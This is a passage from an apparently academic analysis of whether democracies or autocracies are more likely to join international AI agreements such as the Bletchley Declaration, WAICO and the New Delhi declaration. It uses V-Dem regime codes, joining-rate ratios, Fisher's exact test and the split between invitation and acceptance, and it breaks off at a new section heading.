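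Four of the paper's five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the paper describes WAICO's intended role fairly favorably, so its coding of WAICO deserves close scrutiny. That coding relied on a Chinese government proposal and has been accurate so far, though one score is now out of date. The authors correctly predicted that the founding agreement would set no political condition for membership. They also predicted that members would be mostly developing countries, and 34 of the 37 states on SESEC's list are in Asia, Africa or Latin America and the Caribbean. They gave WAICO 1 out of 5 for formal structure, on a scale that gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO now has a charter and a list of members, and the charter provides for a secretariat, so it would score about 3.

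### What counts as joining

News reports use "taking part" for very different acts by states. The acts below are listed roughly from least to most demanding.

Attending a conference is not the same as joining an agreement. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended the Shanghai conference that opened the day after the WAICO signing, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), but well under half as many states had signed. Attendance still helps show which states could have joined. The American and British governments sent delegations to Paris and chose not to endorse the text, whereas a government that did not attend may not have had that choice. The countries attending Bletchley all joined the declaration, so there is no variation among them to explain.

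Endorsement is the weakest act that counts as joining. It includes putting a country's name to a summit statement, adhering to a recommendation and co-sponsoring a UN resolution, none of which is enforceable.

Signing a treaty goes a little further, because a state that has signed must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's purpose, even before it ratifies. Otherwise, signing can take very little effort. Deputy prime ministers signed the WAICO agreement for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, but Georgia and Tanzania left it to their ambassadors in Beijing two weeks later. Portfolio reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the European convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of binding law but so far mostly lets governments show what they support. Joining a standing body that has no treaty, such as the GPAI, belongs at about this level too, since it brings continuing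 work but no legal duty.

Ratifying or accepting a treaty binds a state to it once the treaty is in force. Ratifications would be the best evidence of commitment if there were more of them, but in the autumn of 2026 the only known cases were the EU for the European convention, and China and Russia for WAICO. Three ratifications are too few to test a theory about regime type, and two of them came from WAICO's host, China, and one of China's closest partners.

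Ratification also takes more steps for some governments than for others. The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, and the EU's member governments then had to agree as well, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian legal news report. Russia needed only a government decree. A democracy may therefore ratify more slowly than an autocracy because of its procedures, even if it is just as willing to join.

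Funding needs a separate column, because a state can pay for a testing institute without signing anything, or ratify a treaty and contribute no money. Where the figures exist, funding may be the most reliable measure of commitment, because a government has to find the money again every year.

A study should therefore record the most demanding act each state has taken in each arrangement, and compare states only at the same level. Adding up points would be a mistake, because there is no reason to think that three endorsements equal one ratification. It is better to count twice, once for states that have at least endorsed an arrangement and once for those that have signed a treaty or joined a standing body. Two counts would also show whether democracies lead at only one level, which would be a finding too.

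### Keeping safety apart from chips and development

An arrangement counts as a safety agreement if it names a harm that AI systems might cause, such as misuse by criminals or loss of human control, and its main commitments are steps for governments, or the companies they oversee, to take to reduce that harm. The word "safe" is not enough to identify one, because nearly every text on AI now contains it. Most other arrangements are broader governance arrangements, but one whose main commitments concern trade, chips or access to technology is a supply-chain or development pact, regardless of what its preamble says.

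WAICO and Pax Silica both fail the second part. WAICO's stated aims include reducing risks, but its three priorities are about access, industry and the UN. The San Francisco Declaration is mainly about protecting AI from thieves and hostile governments, rather than protecting people from AI as a safety agreement does. The two aims overlap, since a stolen model could be misused. The participants also plan a working group on AI security and resilience, according to the Hong Kong news report *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (etnet, 2026). Either body could qualify later if safety became its main work. The summits on military AI are left out because they deal with how armed forces use the technology.

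| Arrangement | Date and sponsor | Entry rule | Act and legal force | Place of safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 2023, UK | Invitation | Endorsement, not binding | Main subject | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul texts | 2024, South Korea and UK | Invitation | Endorsement, not binding | Main subject | Leaders: 10 and the EU; ministers: 27 and the EU |
| Safety institute network | 2024, US | Invitation; needs a testing body | Membership, not binding | Main subject | 10 at launch, including the EU |
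| Hiroshima process | 2023, G7 | G7 membership; wider Friends Group | Endorsement, not binding | Main subject; duties fall on companies | 7 and the EU; 49 Friends at launch |
| Paris statement | 2025, France and India | Invitation | Endorsement, not binding | Minor theme | About 60, including organizations |
| New Delhi declaration | 2026, India | Invitation | Endorsement, not binding | One of seven themes | About 90, including organizations |
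| OECD principles | 2019, OECD | OECD members; others may adhere | Adherence, not binding | One of five principles | 47 in 2024, including the EU |
| GPAI | 2020, Canada and France | Shared values and members' consensus | Membership, not binding | One of several themes | 44 in 2024 |
| European convention | 2024, Council of Europe | Negotiating states; others later by invitation | Treaty, not in force in September 2026 | Secondary to rights | Over a dozen states and the EU signed; only the EU ratified |
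| UN resolutions, panel and Dialogue | 2024–2025, UN | UN membership | Co-sponsorship or vote, not binding | One of several themes | 193 |
| WAICO | 2026, China | Any state | Treaty; entry into force unclear | Secondary to development | 38 signed |
| San Francisco Declaration | 2026, US | Partners in Pax Silica | Signed declaration, not a treaty | Secondary to supply chains | 10 |

Only the first four rows are safety agreements by this test, and democracies sponsored all four, so limiting the study to them brings back its original problem. They can show whether autocracies join safety agreements organized by democracies, but not whether democracies would join one organized by an autocracy, because no autocracy has offered them one yet. It makes sense to count members for the four safety agreements first and then for the whole table, and to trust a result more if it appears in both.

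An emergency channel between the United States and China would, if added, make the short list less lopsided, because its only members would be one democracy and one autocracy. The two countries would use it to notify each other of serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed the channel in September 2026, VOA reports. It would pass both parts of the test, but it was not yet operating in mid-November.

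## Coding regimes and counting who joined

To compare joining rates, a researcher needs a regime code for every state and, for each arrangement, a list of the states that joined and a list of those that could have. Some choices in coding regimes and compiling these lists can reverse the answer.

### Three measures of democracy

V-Dem's four classes come from continuous indices that run from 0 to 1. The main alternatives to V-Dem are the ratings from Freedom House, a US non-profit, and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company. Freedom House scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100 and sorts countries into Free, Partly Free and Not Free. The EIU scores countries out of 10 on elections, civil liberties, political participation, political culture and how well the government functions. It sorts them into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and authoritarian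 regimes.

V-Dem, Freedom House and the EIU mostly agree about Norway and North Korea but disagree about several countries that matter a great deal for AI. The table compares V-Dem's classes for the end of 2025, from Nord and colleagues, with the ratings for 2024 in Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* and the EIU's *Democracy Index 2024*.

| Country | V-Dem | Freedom House | EIU |
|---|---|---|---|
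| India | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free | Flawed democracy |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free | Flawed democracy |
| Indonesia | Electoral autocracy, borderline democracy | Partly Free | Flawed democracy |
| Hungary | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free | Flawed democracy |
| Ukraine | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free | Hybrid regime |
| Türkiye | Electoral autocracy | Not Free | Hybrid regime |
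| United States | Electoral democracy, borderline liberal | Free | Flawed democracy |

V-Dem classifies India, Singapore, Indonesia and Hungary as autocracies, while the EIU classifies them as flawed democracies. Singapore probably does better in the EIU index because it also measures how well a government functions, which has little to do with whether the opposition can win. Ukraine's code partly reflects the war, since the country has held no national elections since Russia's full-scale invasion.

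Dividing states into democracies and autocracies also hides differences within each group. The United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 on V-Dem's liberal democracy index in 2025, the largest one-year drop in its history, but it still counts as a democracy. In a commentary printed with the report by Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's principal investigators call the cut-offs between classes arbitrary and warn that countries in the same class may be quite different.

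An alternative is to use the continuous index and estimate how the chance of joining changes as a country's score rises. This avoids the cut-offs, but a simple version treats a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 as equal to one from 0.45 to 0.55, though only the second may mean that voters have gained the power to remove their government. The two-way split is the easiest to check by hand, so it makes sense to start there and then check how the result changes when borderline countries are moved to the other group.

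### Who joined what

Five arrangements cover a reasonable range: two safety agreements (the Bletchley Declaration and the safety institute network), a human rights treaty, a very broad summit text and a China-led organization.

The UK government named all 28 Bletchley countries. By June 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe convention, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The network's members include nine countries and the EU, according to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). The official New Delhi list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Published totals for New Delhi differ because countries kept joining. The count rose from 88 on 21 February to 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala signed up, according to IANS's *91 countries and global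 organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

The WAICO count uses the 37 signatories that SESEC names. The names for the original 29 fit the regional totals in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The count leaves out the unnamed 38th founder and Bangladesh, which chose to be an observer, according to Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

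The table sorts the states by V-Dem's classes for the end of 2025. V-Dem does not classify some very small states.

| Arrangement | Democracies | Autocracies | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Netherlands, Nigeria, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, UK, US | China, India, Indonesia, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates | None |
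| European convention | Armenia, Canada, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Switzerland, UK, US, Uruguay | Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Ukraine | Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino |
| Safety institute network | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, UK, US | Singapore | None |
| New Delhi | All UN members that V-Dem classes as democracies except Argentina, Barbados, Cape Verde, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Ghana, Honduras, Jamaica, Lesotho, Liberia, Malawi, Malaysia, Moldova, Mongolia, Montenegro, Namibia, Nigeria, North Macedonia, Panama, São Tomé and Príncipe, Solomon Islands, South Africa, Timor-Leste, Uruguay, Vanuatu | Albania, Bangladesh, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Egypt, Ethiopia, Hungary, India, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Mexico, Morocco, Mozambique, Myanmar, Oman, Philippines, Russia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia,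 Serbia, Singapore, Tajikistan, Tanzania, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan | Liechtenstein |
| WAICO | Brazil, Kenya, Lesotho, Malaysia, Senegal, South Africa | Algeria, Belarus, Cambodia, Cameroon, China, Congo (Brazzaville), Cuba, Ethiopia, Georgia, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia, Sudan, Tajikistan, Tanzania, Togo, Uzbekistan, Venezuela, Vietnam, Zambia | Brunei, Dominica |

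Georgia is the only state that has signed both the European convention and the WAICO agreement.

The next table shows each arrangement's regime composition, excluding members that V-Dem does not classify. These shares should be compared with those among UN members, because seven of V-Dem's 179 units, such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, are not in the UN. The other 172 are 85 democracies and 87 autocracies. The last column shows how each share would change if all the countries that V-Dem marks as close to the line between democracy and autocracy were counted as autocracies, or all as democracies.

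| Arrangement | Democracies | Autocracies | Democratic share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 18 | 10 | 64% | 57–68% |
| European convention | 13 | 4 | 76% | 65–88% |
| Safety institute network | 8 | 1 | 89% | 78–89% |
| New Delhi | 60 | 29 | 67% | 62–71% |
| WAICO | 6 | 29 | 17% | 11–23% |
| UN members | 85 | 87 | 49% | 42–53% |

The ranges don't overlap with the one for UN members, so V-Dem's borderline cases can't explain why four of the arrangements are more democratic than the world and WAICO is much less so. The gaps in the WAICO list can't explain it either, because if we count Brunei, an absolute monarchy, as an autocracy, Dominica as a democracy, and the unnamed founder as either, WAICO's share of democracies is still between 18 and 21 percent.

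The regime codes are for 2025, which is a weakness because some of the signatures are older. Tallberg and Vikberg used each state's regime in the year before it could join, which is the better rule. The 2025 codes meet that rule for New Delhi and WAICO but not for Bletchley. Indonesia became an autocracy in V-Dem's data only recently, and counting it as a democracy would make the Bletchley split 19 democracies to 9 autocracies.

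### What one country can do to a small group

Borderline cases matter more when an agreement has few members. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the San Francisco Declaration, the US-led supply-chain text, with its ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Six of them, or 60 percent, are democracies under V-Dem's classification. Counting India as a democracy raises the share to 70 percent, and counting Singapore as well, as the EIU would, raises it to 80 percent.

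Recoding one member moves the democratic share by 100/n percentage points, where n is the number of classified members. Recoding India moves it by ten points in San Francisco and about one in New Delhi. The effect on a comparison of joining rates is larger. Democracies were about 1.5 times as likely as autocracies to sign the San Francisco text if India is coded as an autocracy, and 2.3 times as likely if it is coded as a democracy. A headline about "democracies leading on secure AI supply chains" could depend on how one country is coded.

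India would count for less if more states signed. US officials expected Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign the following week, according to the Turkish news channel Anews. With those three included, India would account for about eight points.

Two measures can also give the same share of democracies while disagreeing about which states are democracies. The EIU rates Kenya a hybrid regime and Singapore a flawed democracy, whereas the other measure counts Kenya as a democracy but not Singapore, so both give eight democracies among the safety institute network's nine members.

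### From shares to joining rates

To find out whether democracies were more likely to join, one has to count the states that did not join as well as the members. For WAICO, which is open to any state, these counts form a two-by-two table of regime type (democracy or not) by membership (joined or not).

| | Signed | Did not sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 6 | 79 | 85 |
| Autocracies | 29 | 58 | 87 |

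The joining rate is the number that signed divided by the total in the row, and the ratio of joining rates is the democracies' rate divided by the autocracies':

(6/85) ÷ (29/87) = 7.1% ÷ 33.3% ≈ 0.21.

A ratio of 1 would mean that democracies and autocracies joined equally often. Here democracies joined about a fifth as often as autocracies.

The denominator is harder to choose for the other agreements. The Bletchley and New Delhi summits were by invitation, so a count over all UN members treats uninvited states as having stayed away. For the network, a better pool is the 28 Bletchley countries, since all nine members came from that group. For the European convention, the better pool is the 57 states that negotiated the text, minus the 27 EU members, for reasons explained below.

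| Arrangement | States counted as eligible | Democracies that joined | Autocracies that joined | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | UN members | 18 of 85 (21%) | 10 of 87 (11%) | 1.8 |
| European convention | Negotiating states outside the EU | 13 of 17 (76%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 1.5 |
| Safety institute network | Bletchley countries | 8 of 18 (44%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4.4 |
| New Delhi | UN members | 60 of 85 (71%) | 29 of 87 (33%) | 2.1 |
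| WAICO | UN members | 6 of 85 (7%) | 29 of 87 (33%) | 0.2 |

Using all UN members for the network too would have given a ratio of 8.2 instead of 4.4. Much of that larger gap would only reflect that the countries at Bletchley were already more democratic than the world as a whole.

### How to count the European Union

The EU joined four of the five arrangements in its own name. The counts above leave it out because it has no V-Dem class. However, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, includes it among the network's "ten countries".

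The harder question is what to do with its 27 members, of which V-Dem classes all but Hungary as democracies. For New Delhi there is no problem, because all 27 endorsed the text themselves. For the European convention, none of them signed separately. The EU signed and ratified, and declared that the convention would apply wherever the EU treaties do. There are three ways to treat those countries:

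| Treatment of the 27 EU members | Democracies | Autocracies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible, but did not sign | 13 of 43 (30%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 0.7 |
| Left out | 13 of 17 (76%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 1.5 |
| Covered by the EU's signature | 39 of 43 (91%) | 5 of 9 (56%) | 1.6 |

The first row counts Germany and Sweden as refusals even though they had already joined through the EU, which makes autocracies look more willing than democracies to join a treaty on human rights and democracy. The second row avoids this error, and the third shows who the treaty would cover.

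The same issue affects the network. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU (IAPS, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024), whereas France has its own seat. Five of the Bletchley countries, including Germany and Italy, take part only through the EU. Excluding those five, 8 of 13 democracies joined the network, and the ratio rises from 4.4 to 6.2.

### Could it be chance?

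With only nine states, a split as lopsided as eight democracies to one autocracy could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this unusual if regime type were unrelated to joining.

Imagine that the network's nine places had gone to the 28 Bletchley countries by lottery. The chance that exactly k of the winners would be democracies is

C(18, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(28, 9),

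where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The top of the fraction counts the ways to pick k of the 18 democracies and fill the remaining places from the 10 autocracies. The bottom counts all the ways to pick nine countries from 28, of which there are 6,906,900.

A random draw has a 6.3 percent chance of including eight democracies and a 0.7 percent chance of including nine. The usual form of the test also counts results in the other direction that are no more likely than the observed one, which here are draws with three or fewer democracies. These add 2.8 percent, bringing the total, called the p-value, to 9.8 percent. A lottery would produce a split at least this unusual about one time in ten, so the network is only suggestive evidence of a gap.

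Leaving out the five countries represented only by the EU lowers the p-value to 2.9 percent. Many journals treat 5 percent as the threshold for a finding, so whether the network's result counts as one would depend on how the EU is counted. This is a good reason to report the numbers without applying the threshold.

The same test gives p-values of about 10 percent for Bletchley, 36 percent for the European convention, and less than 0.1 percent for New Delhi and WAICO. Chance is a poor explanation for the last two, but the test can't distinguish regime type from other factors that tend to go with it, such as wealth or region.

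It also assumes that states decide separately, and they often don't. The 27 EU members make up almost a third of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi text. Without them, 34 of 59 democracies and 28 of 86 autocracies endorsed it, and the ratio of the two endorsement rates falls from 2.1 to 1.8.

### Counting pairs

Counting pairs is enough to test the claim about them. Since n states form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the 60 democracies on the New Delhi list form 1,770 of the 3,570 pairs that all 85 democracies could form. Two democracies chosen at random therefore have a 49.6 percent chance of both being on the list. The number of mixed pairs is the number of democracies multiplied by the number of autocracies.

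| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Both in New Delhi | Both in WAICO | Average memberships shared, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two democracies | 3,570 | 49.6% | 0.4% | 0.57 |
| Two autocracies | 3,741 | 10.9% | 10.9% | 0.23 |
| One of each | 7,395 | 23.5% | 2.4% | 0.29 |

Pairs of states with similar regimes share 0.40 of these memberships on average and mixed pairs share 0.29, so the claim holds in the raw counts, but only because of the democracies. Two autocracies share slightly fewer memberships than an autocracy and a democracy do, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency for similar regimes to join the same agreements.

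The three kinds of pair add up to 14,706, but they come from only 172 states, so they are not 14,706 independent observations. If Argentina had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, that one decision would have created 60 new pairs of democracies and 29 new mixed pairs. A standard regression that treats each pair as separate evidence would count Argentina's decision 171 times, once for every other state, and its margin of error would be far too small.

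One remedy is to keep the membership lists fixed, shuffle the regime labels among the states several thousand times, and count how often the shuffled labels produce a membership gap between regime types as large as the real one. Each state's decisions stay together, so the test doesn't treat them as independent observations. Shuffling states individually still doesn't account for blocs such as the EU, whose labels would have to move as a group.

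The whole table can be derived from the joining rates, so it is not separate evidence of a gap.

### The raw pattern

Across the five arrangements, democracies average 1.24 memberships and autocracies 0.84. The gap depends heavily on which arrangements are counted, since adding a second body like WAICO would nearly close it.

Comparing New Delhi with WAICO is more informative because both are recent and broad and require little on safety. Of the 87 autocracies, 29 joined New Delhi and 29 joined WAICO, including 16 that joined both. Splitting the states into V-Dem's four classes shows where the two differ.

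| Class | Endorsed New Delhi | Signed WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracies | 28 of 30 (93%) | 0 of 30 (0%) |
| Electoral democracies | 32 of 55 (58%) | 6 of 55 (11%) |
| Electoral autocracies | 20 of 54 (37%) | 20 of 54 (37%) |
| Closed autocracies | 9 of 33 (27%) | 9 of 33 (27%) |

The link between regime type and joining here comes entirely from democracies, especially liberal ones. This matches the simpler of Tallberg and Vikberg's two models. In their fuller model, most of the link came from autocracies.

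These counts are weak evidence that a sponsor's regime affects who joins. India hosted the New Delhi summit, and if V-Dem is right about India, an autocracy attracted a membership that was two-thirds democratic. Signing a treaty is also a greater commitment than endorsing a text, and some democracies may have been willing to endorse a Chinese text but not to sign a treaty so soon after it opened. Finally, the 30 liberal democracies are mostly rich countries, many of them allied with the United States, so a table that sorted states by income or alliance would show the same zero.

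## Separating who was invited from who chose to join

A joining rate combines two decisions. A host or the existing members decide which states may join, and then each of those states decides whether to accept:

chance of joining = chance of being eligible or invited × chance of accepting once invited.

The democracies' joining rate divided by the autocracies' joining rate likewise equals the ratio of their invitation rates multiplied by the ratio of their acceptance rates. Two hypothetical clubs show why this matters.

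| Club | Step | Democracies | Autocracies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | Invited | 34 of 85 | 6 of 87 | 5.8 |
| Selective | Accepted | 34 of 34 | 6 of 6 | 1.0 |
| Open | Invited | 85 of 85 | 87 of 87 | 1.0 |
| Open | Accepted | 34 of 85 | 6 of 87 | 5.8 |

Both clubs end up with 34 democracies and 6 autocracies, and in both a democracy was 5.8 times as likely as an autocracy to join. Someone who saw only the membership lists could not tell the clubs apart. But every state the selective club invited joined, so its record contains no sign that autocracies were less willing. Regime affinity may have influenced whom the host invited, if it preferred states with a political system like its own, but it did not show in how the invited states responded.

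The two steps also affect each other. A host can leave out states it expects to refuse, or weaken the text until all its guests can accept it. A high acceptance rate may therefore show only that the host correctly predicted what states would accept.

### Bletchley, where every guest signed

The British government chose the guests for the Bletchley summit. It promised in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) to bring together "a small number of countries", along with researchers, companies and campaigners who had already thought about the subject. Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, objected at the time that such a narrow meeting could not produce a global approach and said China was doing more to involve developing countries.

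The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees from the day before the summit, includes 27 governments besides the British one. Of these, 26 originally supported the declaration. The exception, New Zealand, had held an election two weeks earlier and did not yet have a new government. It joined the declaration in October 2024, so it probably had no objection to the text. Chile supported the declaration but is not on the attendance list. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that every nation represented had signed.

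All 18 democracies and all 10 autocracies on the attendance list joined. Democracies were 1.8 times as likely as autocracies to join, and that whole difference arose before the summit. Some of it could still reflect governments' choices, because the list shows only who planned to attend, so we can't tell which of the absent governments declined an invitation and which never received one.

China's invitation was the most disputed. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed it in September 2023, a week after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which the researcher denied. Some Conservative members of parliament wanted the government to label China a threat. HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row* quotes Cleverly's reply that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding one of the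 leading AI nations. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, objected to the invitation because of China's regime type, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control.

Sunak defended the decision to invite China a week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), saying that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. The American ambassador in London distanced the US from the decision, saying "This is the UK invitation, this is not the US," according to Asia Financial's *China Joins US, EU in Vow to Tackle ‘Catastrophic’ AI Harm Risk*. Truss and Sunak disagreed about whether states should be invited for their shared values or their AI capability. If Truss had won, one fewer autocracy would have signed the declaration, and a researcher might have taken China's absence as evidence that autocracies avoid safety agreements.

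### The smaller meeting on the second day

The British applied a different rule on the summit's second day. Ten countries and the EU agreed to work together on testing new models for dangerous capabilities, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The ten were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. This group included nine of the 18 democracies that supported the declaration, but only one of the 10 autocracies, Singapore.

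Nobody outside the talks can tell how much of that gap was due to Britain, the host. Its deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said it might not be appropriate for China to join sessions for "like-minded countries". But China's science ministry said afterwards that its vice minister had attended the second day's meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not Acknowledge*. China did not agree to the testing plan, and the ministry would not say why. Britain may not have offered China a place in the plan, or China may have declined.

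The summit in Seoul six months later used the same invitation list and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. The same ten countries and the EU from the second day's group adopted the leaders' declaration there. China was invited to the ministers' meeting but is not among the 27 countries that backed the ministers' statement, so its absence from that list looks more like a choice.

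All ten countries in the testing group of November 2023 now take part in the network of AI safety institutes, eight with their own seats and Germany and Italy through the EU. Kenya is the only other country with its own seat. Among the 28 countries that supported the Bletchley Declaration, democracies were 4.4 times as likely as autocracies to take a seat in the network, one of the largest gaps in the raw counts. But the gap was already about that large in the testing group, a year before the network existed. Capability may explain part of it, because the meeting on the summit's second day was for governments with AI developers in their countries. Membership in the network is very weak evidence of which states would have accepted an open invitation.

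### A Coruña, where most guests declined

Measuring states' willingness to join requires a meeting where many invited states declined to join. The best example comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which are not on the list of AI safety agreements.

The third of these summits, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, drew 85 countries, but only 35 endorsed the final text, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*. The United States and China declined to endorse the text, which is not binding. *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) asks governments to test military AI systems, review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, keep clear chains of command and consider crisis hotlines to prevent unintended escalation.

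More countries endorsed the text later, and by July 2026 *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, listed 45. V-Dem classifies 36 of them as democracies and nine as autocracies: Albania, Georgia, Hungary, Morocco, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore, Türkiye and Ukraine. Among all UN members, democracies were about four times as likely as autocracies to endorse the text.

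That figure still mixes attendance with acceptance. There is no public list of the 40 or so countries that attended without endorsing, so we can't code them by regime. But if we assume that all 45 endorsers attended, we can calculate the acceptance rates that different mixes of regimes among the guests would imply.

| Democracies among the 85 attending | Democracies that endorsed | Autocracies that endorsed | Ratio |
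|---|---|---|---|
| 43 (about half) | 36 of 43 (84%) | 9 of 42 (21%) | 3.9 |
| 57 (two-thirds) | 36 of 57 (63%) | 9 of 28 (32%) | 2.0 |
| 68 (four-fifths) | 36 of 68 (53%) | 9 of 17 (53%) | 1.0 |

Democracies and autocracies would have accepted at the same rate only if 68 of the world's 85 democracies had attended alongside just 17 autocracies. That is possible at a summit in Europe but seems unlikely. Democracies were probably more willing to endorse this text, perhaps by a factor of about two.

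Even so, not all of that difference can be credited to regime type. Twenty-two of the 45 endorsers belong to the EU, as does the host. Outside the EU, 15 of 59 democracies and 8 of 86 autocracies endorsed the text. Leaving out EU members therefore lowers the ratio of democracies' endorsement rate to autocracies' among UN members from about 4.1 to 2.7. The five EU members that did not endorse the text are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. All but Slovakia border Russia, but so do Finland, Norway, Georgia and Ukraine, which did endorse it. This gives mixed support to the finding from weapons treaties that states in dangerous surroundings hold back.

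The reasons delegates gave had little to do with regime type. Some countries hesitated because of tension between the United States and its European allies. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some countries were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Democracies and autocracies can equally face the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not.

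The earlier military summits make regime type seem an even weaker explanation for the choices of the two largest AI powers. In The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, around 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action", including the United States but not China. By 2026 neither would sign. China was an autocracy and the United States a democracy throughout, so regime type can't explain either change. Over those three years, the texts became more specific and the United States changed presidents.

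### Southeast Asia and the Global Partnership on AI

States invited to a summit have a text to accept or decline. When a state never applied to join a standing body, its absence is harder to interpret, because the state may have disliked the body's aims or expected a refusal.

In *Governance of artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia* (2024), Andrew Keith tried to separate who was invited from who chose to join by looking at what governments wanted from AI policy. Singapore was then the only Southeast Asian member of the Global Partnership on AI. Keith compared the AI policies of four non-members, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, with those of two members, Singapore and Australia. He used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds themes by detecting words that tend to appear together, and also analysed the documents himself.

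The policies were largely compatible and differed mainly in emphasis. GPAI, Australia and Singapore stressed ethics, while the four non-members stressed the skills of their people. All four non-members had also approved UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, so they were not avoiding international commitments on the subject.

Keith suggests that GPAI's restrictive admission process, uneven global membership and limited translations may have kept countries away. He recommends that GPAI judge applicants on AI instead of on their political systems, admit regional organizations other than the EU, and recruit the five G20 members that had not yet joined.

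Regime type poorly explains who was in and who was out here. V-Dem classes Singapore, which was in, as an autocracy and Malaysia, which was out, as a democracy. The values test evidently did not keep every autocracy out, but it could still have discouraged governments that expected members to apply it more strictly to them than to Singapore.

Keith's evidence shows that conflicting policies probably weren't the main obstacle. But it doesn't show that the entry procedure was the main obstacle, because he doesn't establish that any of the four governments applied and failed. A government might also have a policy much like Australia's but see no benefit in another set of meetings.

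These countries' choices when entry was easier give his argument some support. Indonesia and Thailand signed the Paris summit's statement in 2025, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives* (2025). Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam signed the agreement founding WAICO, which is open to any state. So each of the four has joined at least one arrangement that had no test of shared values. But WAICO also offers more of the training and development that their policies emphasised, which could have attracted them as much as the open membership did.

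Governments have unequal opportunities to take part before they decide whether to join. Brookings' *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* notes that Singapore chaired a session at Bletchley, while Thailand and Vietnam did not attend. A government that has never attended such meetings has had less chance to shape the text and probably has fewer officials who know what joining would involve.

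### Clubs that choose their friends

In *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), Christina Davis argues that many international organizations work like social clubs, whose members have wide discretion over whom to admit. Vague entry rules let members favour states that share their foreign policy interests and turn away others that are just as well qualified, so the rules may be a poor guide to who gets in. She finds that geopolitical alignment, measured by indicators such as alliances, helps predict membership even in economic organizations.

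The OECD's early history fits this account. Spain and Portugal were dictatorships when they became founding members in 1961, but Portugal belonged to NATO and Spain hosted American bases. Singapore's seat in the testing group at Bletchley may be a recent example, since Singapore is a close security partner of the United States, although its capable government AI programme could also explain the seat.

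Davis's argument makes it harder to treat invitations as evidence of regime affinity. Most American allies are democracies, so a host that invited only allies of the United States would invite mostly democracies even if it ignored regime type. The best evidence of the host's motives would come from allied autocracies and non-aligned democracies, but a group of ten countries includes hardly any of these.

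### Joining what one already intends to do

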